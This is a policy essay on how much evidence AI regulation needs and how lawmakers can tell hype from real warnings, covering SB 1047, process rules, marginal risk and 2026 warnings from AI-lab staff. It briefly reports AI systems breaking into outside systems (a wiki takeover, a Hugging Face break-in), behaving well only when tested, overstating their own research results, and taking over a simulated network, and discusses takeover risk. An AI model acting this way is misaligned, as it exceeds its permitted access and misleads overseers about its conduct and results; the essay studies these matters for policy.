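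Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The most restrictive clause would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

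In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called California's AI bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. Its opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She was right if she meant demonstrated harm, but that would also be true the day before the first disaster. To show that the risk was low, she needed studies that had looked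 for the danger and failed to find it.

Her stronger objection was that standard tests for critical harm did not exist, so the bill relied on guidance that nobody had yet written. This objection concerns evidence for the *remedy*, and it matters even if the danger is real. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that nobody can enforce rules for AI chips that depend on mechanisms that don't exist yet, and says governments should fund the research first. The version of SB 1047 that passed three weeks after Lofgren's letter asked developers only to "consider" official guidance and to take reasonable care. Developers could have obeyed that version, but they would still have had to guess which tests a court would later find adequate.

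Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which presumably means measuring how their abilities are growing and projecting where they are heading. Researchers can produce this evidence before anyone is hurt. Much of his criticism concerned the bill's focus on model size. He thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous, while large ones would face strict rules even for their most basic uses.

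In a California State Senate press release, Wiener criticized Newsom for calling the risks urgent while urging caution. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence. Urgency and caution are compatible, since a bad law can be worse than a good one passed slightly later. A fairer complaint is that Newsom never said what the analysis would have to find before he would sign a similar bill.

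### Commitment and marginal risk

Newsom announced that he would work on the analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers had published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which argued that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that a major law against a poorly understood risk could do more harm than good. They didn't define "highly committal", but the term surely covers a permanent ban on a type of model and not a request for information.

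When calls for "evidence-based" policy suddenly multiplied, Transformer noted that many of the people making them doubted AI could ever be catastrophic, and that the calls implied leaving catastrophic risks alone until more was known. That reading is unfair to Bommasani and colleagues, who asked for research on extreme risks, more transparency from developers and an early-warning system. They also wanted a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

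They recommended that researchers measure *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technologies such as search engines already pose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make a deadly pathogen, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success with a search engine and a 3-in-100,000 chance with an AI model. The yearly risk of an attack is then about 1% without AI and 3% with it, so the marginal risk is two percentage points. The best AI law could remove only those two points, while controls on laboratory supplies might reduce all three. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) took this second approach in a later letter, which called for federal rules on the physical tools that weapon-makers need.

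Marginal risk is a useful measure for misuse, but it can mislead because the baseline moves with each release. If each new model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success by a tenth compared with the previous model, no single release looks alarming, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times as high. SB 1047 already contained a fairly careful marginal-risk test that partly avoided this problem. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, unless the only other sources were models covered by the bill.

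The other problem is that some dangers have no baseline. Search engines, for example, have never broken out of a test environment, so the marginal risk of loss of control is the whole risk. Asking for the marginal figure is reasonable, but it doesn't make an unknown probability easier to estimate.

### What the evidence leaves out

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence makes lawmakers systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is not a representative sample of the dangers.

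Companies decide much of what the public learns about their AI systems. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily detect when a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to find and often remains after developers remove the insults.

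Evidence is also easier to find for dangers that have a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lull engineers into neglecting safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on every launch would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time. But the warnings were evidence too, so Challenger is a better argument for taking many kinds of evidence seriously than for acting without any.

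These biases are real, but they don't show that catastrophe is likely. Subtle discrimination is also hard to measure, so correcting for that bias might strengthen the case for laws on present harms just as much. Lawmakers have a reason to gather more evidence because what they have is incomplete, but they can't assume what the missing evidence would show.

### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote three claims that the evidence doesn't yet justify acting and invite readers to guess the sources: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a letter about SB 1047 from Lofgren and other members of Congress. S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay and later turned against it, called the demand for scientific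 proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The quiz shows that the wording is similar, but the claim that "the evidence is too weak" can be false about one danger and true about another. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so a person who asks for more evidence is not denying an established fact.

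Casper and colleagues also mention the ozone layer, which is a closer match. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction led people to look for it. Researchers who predict a danger from AI can also say what evidence to look for, and governments can make sure that someone looks for it.

The comparison with tobacco is most useful as a warning about who controls the evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal had company ties that the paper did not disclose. The five included a Meta vice-president and co-founders of several AI firms. A later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them. Readers should have known about these ties. Still, the proposal shows little sign of an attempt to protect the industry, because it favoured transparency requirements and suggested a registry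 of capable models.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. This suggests that companies were not dominating these consultations by flooding officials with technical material, but they could still shape the evidence earlier, by funding research or withholding test results. Companies with good access to officials may also be able to influence them without citing evidence.

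### Laws that produce evidence

If developers hold much of the missing evidence, a government can pass a law to obtain it. Casper and colleagues distinguish *process regulation*, which governs how developers work, from *substantive regulation*, which limits what they may do. Requiring a nutrition label is process regulation, while banning an ingredient is substantive. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because those rules reduce the uncertainty.

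They list 15 objectives for process regulation. Five of them appear below, each beside an invented substantive rule on the same subject:

| Subject | Process rule | Substantive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of powerful models | Developers register each frontier model, even one they don't plan to release | Nobody may train a model above a set size |
| Dangerous abilities | Developers assess the risks and report the results | Nobody may release a model that fails a set test |
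| Theft | Developers describe their security in general terms | Developers must meet a set security standard |
| Loss of control | Developers document any procedure they have for shutting a system down | Developers must build a working off switch |
| Effects after release | Developers report regularly on how people use the model and what harm it does | Developers must block certain uses |

By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 objectives as of February 2025, while the United States had fully met only one, which was having a government institute for AI safety.

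SB 1047 contained both types of rule. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection are process rules, while the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the off-switch requirement are substantive. Lofgren and Eshoo, the bill's best-known critics, wrote that there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law, but in the same letter they welcomed its public reporting requirements and supported its whistleblower protection. They already agreed with Casper and colleagues on those parts of the bill.

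Without a legal duty to document risks, some of the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. An engineer who notices a problem may therefore mention it only in conversation. If every developer had to document its risks, keeping quiet would no longer be the safe choice. Courts could also compare a company's precautions with its competitors', which is another of the 15 objectives, and a company that had done far less would have to explain why.

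Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that 15 sets of paperwork would burden developers. They answer that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That is fair for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small firm without a compliance department. This is a reason to apply the rules only above some threshold of size or cost. Such a threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, as Newsom complained. Catching a harmless model matters less if its developer only has to file an unnecessary form than if it has to cancel the product.

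The second objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues accept that they might, but only if the information collected persuades lawmakers that stricter rules are needed. That is a good answer to anyone who wants policy to follow evidence, but it is slightly incomplete, because an agency that collects reports also gains staff and a reason to seek more power.

Process rules also need evidence, because deciding what developers must report takes some idea of what is dangerous. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, a company under such a law could have argued that the takeover did not demonstrably increase that risk and left it unreported. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have been clearer and would not have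 required proof of a link to catastrophe.

Mandatory tests can also create false confidence. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well only then, the developer gets a clean report but the public is no safer. A government could reduce this problem by changing the tests often and requiring developers to publish their methods.

Even so, rules that produce evidence have gained broad support. The analysis that Newsom commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also led the 2024 proposal. The report treats modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harms. It recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and a system for reporting harm after release. Newsom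 signed a transparency law three months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, similarly recommends that governments set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

### Too much proof or too little

A high standard of evidence can be impossible to meet even when it doesn't require a disaster to have already happened. If lawmakers need conclusive test results before they can pass a law, the developers who control the tests can block it by not running them or not publishing the results.

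A low standard, by contrast, would leave a legislature with no principled way to choose among fears, because "nobody can rule it out" is true of almost any feared effect of a new technology. The legislature would probably favour the most vivid fears. Its mistakes would also do harm. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had held back some of its models from Europe because of the rules there, which deprived Europeans of useful products whether or not the models were dangerous.

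In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Requiring proof of safety would have blocked the models, while someone who wanted proof of danger first would have done nothing. The developers released them with extra safeguards, accepting weak evidence as enough reason for a relatively light precaution that they could change later.

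### A sliding standard

The developers' choice follows a principle that could also guide legislators: the amount of evidence a rule needs should rise with its cost and with how hard it would be to undo. A small formula makes this precise. Let *C* be what a rule costs society if the danger turns out not to be real, and *B* the net benefit if it is. The rule is worth having when the probability that the danger is real is higher than:

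C / (B + C)

Suppose, in invented units, that a reporting duty does a net 199 units of good if the danger is real and 1 unit of harm if it isn't. The duty is justified if the probability of danger is above 0.5%. A ban on releasing certain models might do more good but also far more harm, say 300 units of good and 100 of harm, so it is justified only if the probability is above 25%. Someone who thinks the probability is 5% should support the reporting duty and oppose the ban, and these positions are consistent.

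Being able to repeal a law reduces the cost of passing it by mistake. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year if the danger isn't real and has a benefit of 1,000 if it is. If lawmakers will find out within two years and repeal the rule if it is unnecessary, a mistake costs 20, and the rule is justified if the danger has at least about a 2% chance of being real. If the rule would stay in force for 20 years regardless, a mistake costs 200, and the required probability rises to about 17%. An expiry date can therefore justify a law on evidence that would be too weak for a permanent one, but only if legislators let bad laws expire.

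The US government had applied something like this standard before the veto. In July 2024 a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised against restricting open models for now but recommended monitoring them for emerging risks. Lofgren cited its report as an argument against SB 1047. The report supports her objection to the bill's restrictions, but its advice to monitor also supports process rules.

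A sliding standard settles much of the dispute between the two groups of researchers, because both of their positions follow from it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues wanted process rules without delay. Casper and colleagues are right that people can abuse the phrase "evidence-based", but Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 proposal gives no reason to postpone an incident-reporting law.

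It does not settle how burdensome a given rule would be. Lofgren expected SB 1047 to make developers stop releasing open models, because they would be liable when other people misused the models. If she was right, the bill was burdensome and needed strong evidence. Its supporters considered it the bare minimum, and on that view weaker evidence was enough. So the two sides could have agreed on both the danger and the standard and still disagreed about the bill. At least this disagreement is about how companies respond to liability, and other industries have plenty of experience with that.

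The standard also doesn't supply the probability of catastrophe. People who put it at 0.1% and people who put it at 40% will still disagree about the ban, and those at 0.1% will reject even the reporting duty in the example unless it becomes cheaper or more useful.

### When harm arrives without warning

The sliding standard works best if evidence accumulates as a danger grows. Lawmakers can then require reports first, mandate safeguards if the reports reveal problems, and restrict releases if the safeguards fail. But there might be no clear sign of a danger until it causes a disaster, or the sign might come too late to prevent one. If strong evidence appears two years before a catastrophe and the necessary treaty takes ten years, a government that waits for the evidence will get the treaty eight years too late.

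Lawmakers can save some of that time by deciding in advance, as Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint would allow. A legislature could pass a law today that restricts a model's release only if the model reaches a defined threshold, such as independently breaking into a well-defended network. Sceptics who expect no model to reach the threshold would lose little by voting for the law, and lawmakers would not have to start drafting one during a crisis.

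However, such a law is only as effective as its trigger. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that misconduct as severe as its models' 2026 intrusions was possible, so a trigger based on those tests would not have been activated. Lawmakers could add triggers based on incidents after release, or on how models behave when companies use them internally, since they may show dangerous behaviour there before the public has access to them.

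If a danger would set off none of these triggers, waiting will not produce the evidence that a strict rule normally needs. Legislators must then use the rules for choosing without a reliable probability, and accept either a burdensome law on weak grounds or the chance that no law will come in time. Requiring a warning first would amount to deciding never to act against this kind of danger, but a sceptic can fairly insist that the danger be plausible and that the law expire unless renewed.

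## How can policymakers tell hype from a real problem?

When there is little evidence of a danger, legislators depend on the word of people who predict it. In September 2026, the loudest warnings came from current or recently departed employees of AI companies, two of which were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics called the warnings hype.

Hype is any claim about AI's power, benefit or danger that goes beyond the evidence for it. It comes in three kinds:

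- *Exaggerated ability.* Someone says that an AI system can do a job that it can't yet do, or will do it sooner than it does.
- *Exaggerated benefit or safety.* Representative Jimmy Patronis of Florida said in September that AI "is going to cure cancer", which no AI system has done. Telling the public that a product is harmless without checking belongs here too.
- *Exaggerated danger.* Someone presents a disaster as likelier, nearer or better understood than the evidence allows.

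People tend to notice only the hype that suits their opponents. Amodei opened his September essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That forecast needs as much checking as his warnings, because a legislator who believes it will think any delay does great harm.

### A warning that works as an advertisement

A warning about AI usually combines two claims, that the system will be extremely capable and that people will fail to control it or to stop others from misusing it. An investor can believe the first and dismiss the second. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic that month, wrote of "superhuman systems that can hack anything", a phrase that could be used as advertising if taken out of context.

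*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an AP report published by Fortune, says sceptics have long suspected AI companies of playing up the dangers of AI to make their products seem all-powerful. Quartz read a January 2026 essay by Amodei partly as a "positioning statement". The essay warned of grave dangers and also used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times.

Warning that a product could be catastrophic is a strange way to sell it, though. Drug companies don't announce that a pill might kill every patient to show how strong it is. The warning helps sales only if customers believe the product is powerful but not that it is dangerous, and regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can quote it later. So advertising is a plausible explanation for vague talk of awesome power, but less so for a statement like "we don't have a plan to control this".

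Claims about what a model can do also need different evidence from claims about the danger it poses. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into computers, but not whether people would lose control of it. If the ability turns out to be inflated, the danger is usually smaller too. Critics can therefore answer a warning by showing that the model can't do what its maker says, but not just by pointing out that the warning is good publicity.

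### Two weeks in September

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He called for "extreme caution".

Coxon resigned two days later. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI employees had not fully grasped what might happen, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Nairametrics' *Anthropic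 researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him insisting that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and had not resigned, then publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not the company's. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* also reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, and that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it behave as people intend). Many headlines left out both points.

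Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. His reasons included the Hugging Face break-in and a change that outsiders could not easily see for themselves. Since about the summer, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors. Rival company heads backed him almost at once. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and reports Altman saying that OpenAI had been discussing the same thing for weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, with details still to settle.

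Governments were less receptive to the proposal. In a post calling the danger a hoax, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that slowing down would help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, instead called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

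Several Republicans in Congress doubted the motives of the tech executives warning about AI, according to *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026). Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency" and asked why executives who could stop the work in their own companies were appealing to the government. "There's something else going on there," he said. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big business of using big government to suppress competition. But Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House task force on AI, wanted Congress to act soon, before a "Chernobyl moment" hurt people. He took Trump's post to be about excessive regulation, not all oversight.

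Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, gave the most careful of the sceptical replies at GZERO Media. He told readers to keep saving for retirement. When asked how AI would end humanity, Coxon cited a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, an answer Bremmer found vague. He also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for share offerings while spending enormous amounts of money, much of it borrowed. Excitement would help the offerings, and a slowdown would be convenient for companies struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough.

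Yet Bremmer thought the underlying risks were real. He expected AI to cause crises, some of them deadly, and wanted an independent international body, similar to a central bank, to govern it. So a person can think the rhetoric is exaggerated and still want stronger regulation than most of the alarmed executives have proposed.

### What a motive can show

Knott is complaining about *regulatory capture*, which happens when an industry gets the state to write or apply rules for the industry's benefit. Large AI companies could gain from expensive safety rules that small competitors can't afford. A year earlier, David Sacks had accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

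Critics may be right that a particular rule would shut out competitors. If a company proposes a testing regime that costs $50 million a year, legislators should ask which firms could still afford to compete. They can answer that from the text of the bill and the accounts of smaller firms, without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

The argument from self-interest is much weaker as an argument about the danger itself. Suppose a chief executive with shares to sell would be equally likely to warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not raise anyone's estimate of the danger, and learning about his shares should not lower that estimate below where it stood before he spoke. The warning would count against the danger only if he were more likely to give it when there was nothing to fear. His self-interest is a reason to check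 the claim against other evidence.

Looking for selfish motives also cannot help policymakers tell an honest warning from a dishonest one, because critics can find such a motive whatever a company does. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled ahead of the other companies. A slowdown would therefore protect their lead, but it would also give Musk's company a chance to catch up. If any of the three had opposed a slowdown, critics could have said that it cared only about sales.

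The theory explains some speakers better than others. Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's share offering, which may have cost him a lot of money, depending on his contract. He could have been posting for attention, but a wish to raise the share price would not explain his posts. The theory also doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have no commercial model to promote, campaigned for California's bill in 2024.

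A resignation is easy to overrate for a different reason. If 5,000 people work at the leading companies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of quitting in alarm even when there is no danger, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99%. (Both numbers are invented, but the companies do employ thousands of people.) One dramatic departure is therefore close to what we would expect anyway. The number of people who agree and what they have seen matter more. By that standard, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement with 1,171 signatures, is better evidence for a legislator than Coxon's posts, although many signatories probably own shares in their employers. Signing it was also fairly safe, since the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages in support of it, as Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

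People who deny the danger have interests too. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called Sacks's accusation a convenient line for officials who want faster development and for some of Anthropic's competitors. Trump had built his AI policy on beating China, and a real danger would be a strong objection to that policy. If having an interest were enough to refute a claim, both "catastrophe is likely" and "catastrophe is a hoax" would be refuted.

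Policymakers could listen only to people without a commercial stake. That would remove most of the suspicion about motives, but these people still disagree. Among them, Hinton is very worried, while superforecasters in 2022 thought extinction very unlikely.

Albergotti, who has spent years listening to companies describe themselves, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but self-interest can influence sincere beliefs. Bremmer thinks that AI leaders exaggerate strategically in some cases and subconsciously in others. A person whose career depends on AI being the most important technology in history will find it easy to believe that it is.

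### Does anyone pay for the belief?

Warnings are easy to make, so one way to find out whether people believe their own is to look at what they give up to act on them. Downing asks why executives don't stop making their product if they think it might kill everyone.

The companies answer that stopping alone would achieve little. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and a company that stopped would lose its business while its rivals carried on. Coxon rejects this as an excuse for racing, but it does show how a company could sincerely fear disaster and still continue. A company with no such fear could act the same way, so when a company warns of disaster and changes nothing, outsiders have very little evidence of whether it is sincere.

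On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, and the training run can then use what researchers have learned. Lifland wants a full pause, so a low figure supports his case, but he estimates a larger effect for another of Anthropic's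 measures. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The two to three days measure how much time the delay gives everyone else. To judge Anthropic's sincerity, we need to know how much it gave up. These amounts can differ, but here they are probably linked, since a delay that barely slows a company's progress also barely reduces its lead. The next product may still reach customers several weeks late, which would cost Anthropic some revenue.

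*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the technology newsletter Tech Trenches, doubts that Anthropic sacrificed much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Its commercial models kept arriving on schedule. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

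The newsletter also argues that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, because the shares rose when the news broke, but the rise shows almost nothing about what the delay cost. The shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The prospectus had come out on 26 October, before trading began, so investors already knew about a delay of roughly that kind when they set the first price. Index funds also had to buy the stock on the day of the essay.

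Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 looks like better evidence. Amodei later said that this had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. Outsiders could at least see that the model was not on general sale, though not why.

Other conduct suggests the opposite. Shortly before Hubinger's warning, Anthropic disclosed that it had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to testers outside the United States, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that checks models for dangerous abilities. The export ban that Washington imposed on earlier Mythos models in June may partly explain this. If it doesn't, Anthropic skipped a fairly easy form of the outside scrutiny it asks for.

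People who expect disaster think all of this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he corrects the second figure to 85. He assumes that Claude would reach the critical level of capability after six more generations, so waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks.

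So the delay is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says, though not strong evidence. People have ruined themselves for false beliefs before, so even a ruinous sacrifice would have shown only that the company's leaders believed in the danger.

### Could the claim turn out to be false?

Speakers' motives and sacrifices can show only what they believe, so policymakers also need ways to check whether their claims are true. The easiest is to ask what evidence would count against a claim.

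Hubinger's estimate is hard to test, even though it has a number and a date. If everyone is alive in 2036, he can fairly say that "more than 10%" left plenty of room for that, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if everyone were dead. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, has given a much nearer date, warning in late 2026 of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The nearer date helps only a little, because he warned of a "potential" takeover, which could have been possible even if it never happened.

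Trump's "hoax" claim is no easier to test, since he named nothing that would change his mind. Downing's claim of a "false sense of urgency" could become a testable forecast if he said what AI systems would still be unable to do in a year.

A legislator can ask any witness for an early, testable sign of the harm they predict. Someone who fears a takeover in 2027 should be able to name an ability that models would need by, say, next March, and a test that would reveal it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly break the employees' statement into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. A critic may accept one claim and reject another. People can check the first by measurement, while the other two need argument.

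### Has anyone else tested it?

Some of the summer's most alarming claims were about hacking, and outsiders have tested these unusually well. In August OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would reach "Critical", the highest danger level in its own safety framework. A cynic could have read that as advertising. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and this one imitated a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in.

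Both models took over the network without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had first seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network only in April.

The conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't show that Astra could break into a bank whose security staff were watching, let alone that it can "hack anything". But the alarm was not hype on this point, because the institute, which doesn't sell Astra, concluded that its findings supported the "Critical" rating.

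Amodei's claim that AI was speeding up its own development has also been checked, though less independently. Anthropic invited METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help probably caused most of the increase. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more convincing. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public can't see the evidence on whether the acceleration will continue.

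Outside testing can also show that a claim is exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' own write-ups overstated these results, so anyone who read only the write-ups would have overestimated how close AI is to doing research alone.

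Epoch found an unusual case of exaggerated ability, because no marketing department was involved. The finding also matters outside AI research because legislators and their staff increasingly read AI-drafted material, and a confident summary of an experiment cannot replace its measurements.

METR and Epoch measured different things, so their results can both be right. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, such as engineering work with a clear goal, while Epoch's experiment required a new idea. AI that is excellent at well-specified tasks but poor at producing new ideas can still help a company develop models twice as fast. Epoch's result is also quickly becoming outdated. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so the experiment can't show whether they would have invented it.

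### Has the speaker been right before?

People can check Amodei's record. In March 2025, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That period ended in September 2025. In June 2026, he claimed only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies". Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) later reported a figure from Anthropic's securities filing that matched the forecast, but only at that company and a year after the deadline.

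How far off the forecast was depends on what he meant. If he meant all the world's software, then on this evidence it has not come true. If he meant companies like his own, he was right about the direction but his date was too early, and what he expected within six months may have taken up to eighteen. Many people thought the forecast absurd in 2025, and they have less reason to feel vindicated now than they did that September.

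The lateness matters for law because urgency depends on dates. Amodei's botnet warning also had a short window, six to twelve months from September 2026. If the danger is late by the same factor of three, it will arrive between March 2028 and September 2029. A law that takes two years would then be ready in time or nearly so, but on his dates it would come too late. One missed deadline is far too little evidence for a correction factor, but it justifies asking for plans that still work if the danger comes later than he predicts.

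Sceptics' forecasts have been no better. According to Albergotti, Sacks thought in October 2025 that AI had settled into gradual improvement. A year later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The forecasters of 2022 also gave AI little chance of the mathematical results it achieved in 2025. If policymakers discount Amodei's forecasts because he was a year too early, they should also discount those of people who expected progress several years later than it came.

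| Claim | Could it fail? | Outside check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra may reach "Critical" hacking ability | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | Supported, under conditions that favoured the attacker |
| Amodei: AI is speeding up its own development | Yes | METR, with parts redacted | Supported at Anthropic, size uncertain |
| AI models: their own accounts of their research results | Yes | Epoch AI | Overstated |
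| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | Yes | None, only a company filing | Late |
| Hubinger: over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Hardly | None possible | Unknown |
| Trump: the danger is a hoax | No | None possible | Unknown |

### Where the tests stop

The claims that passed are all about what models can do or what is happening inside a company, not about extinction. The British test makes it more believable that an AI system could take over computers whose operators want to protect them, which is one step in several scenarios for losing control of AI. It doesn't show whether a system would try, whether defenders would stop it, or whether anyone would die. More successful attacks on simulated networks would not answer those questions, so a legislator could accept every result in the table and still put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or at 20%.

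An untestable claim can still be true. Hubinger's estimate is untestable because of its subject, and more careful wording would not change that. An official who considered only testable claims would end up with good rules on hacking and none on the risks that are hardest to measure.

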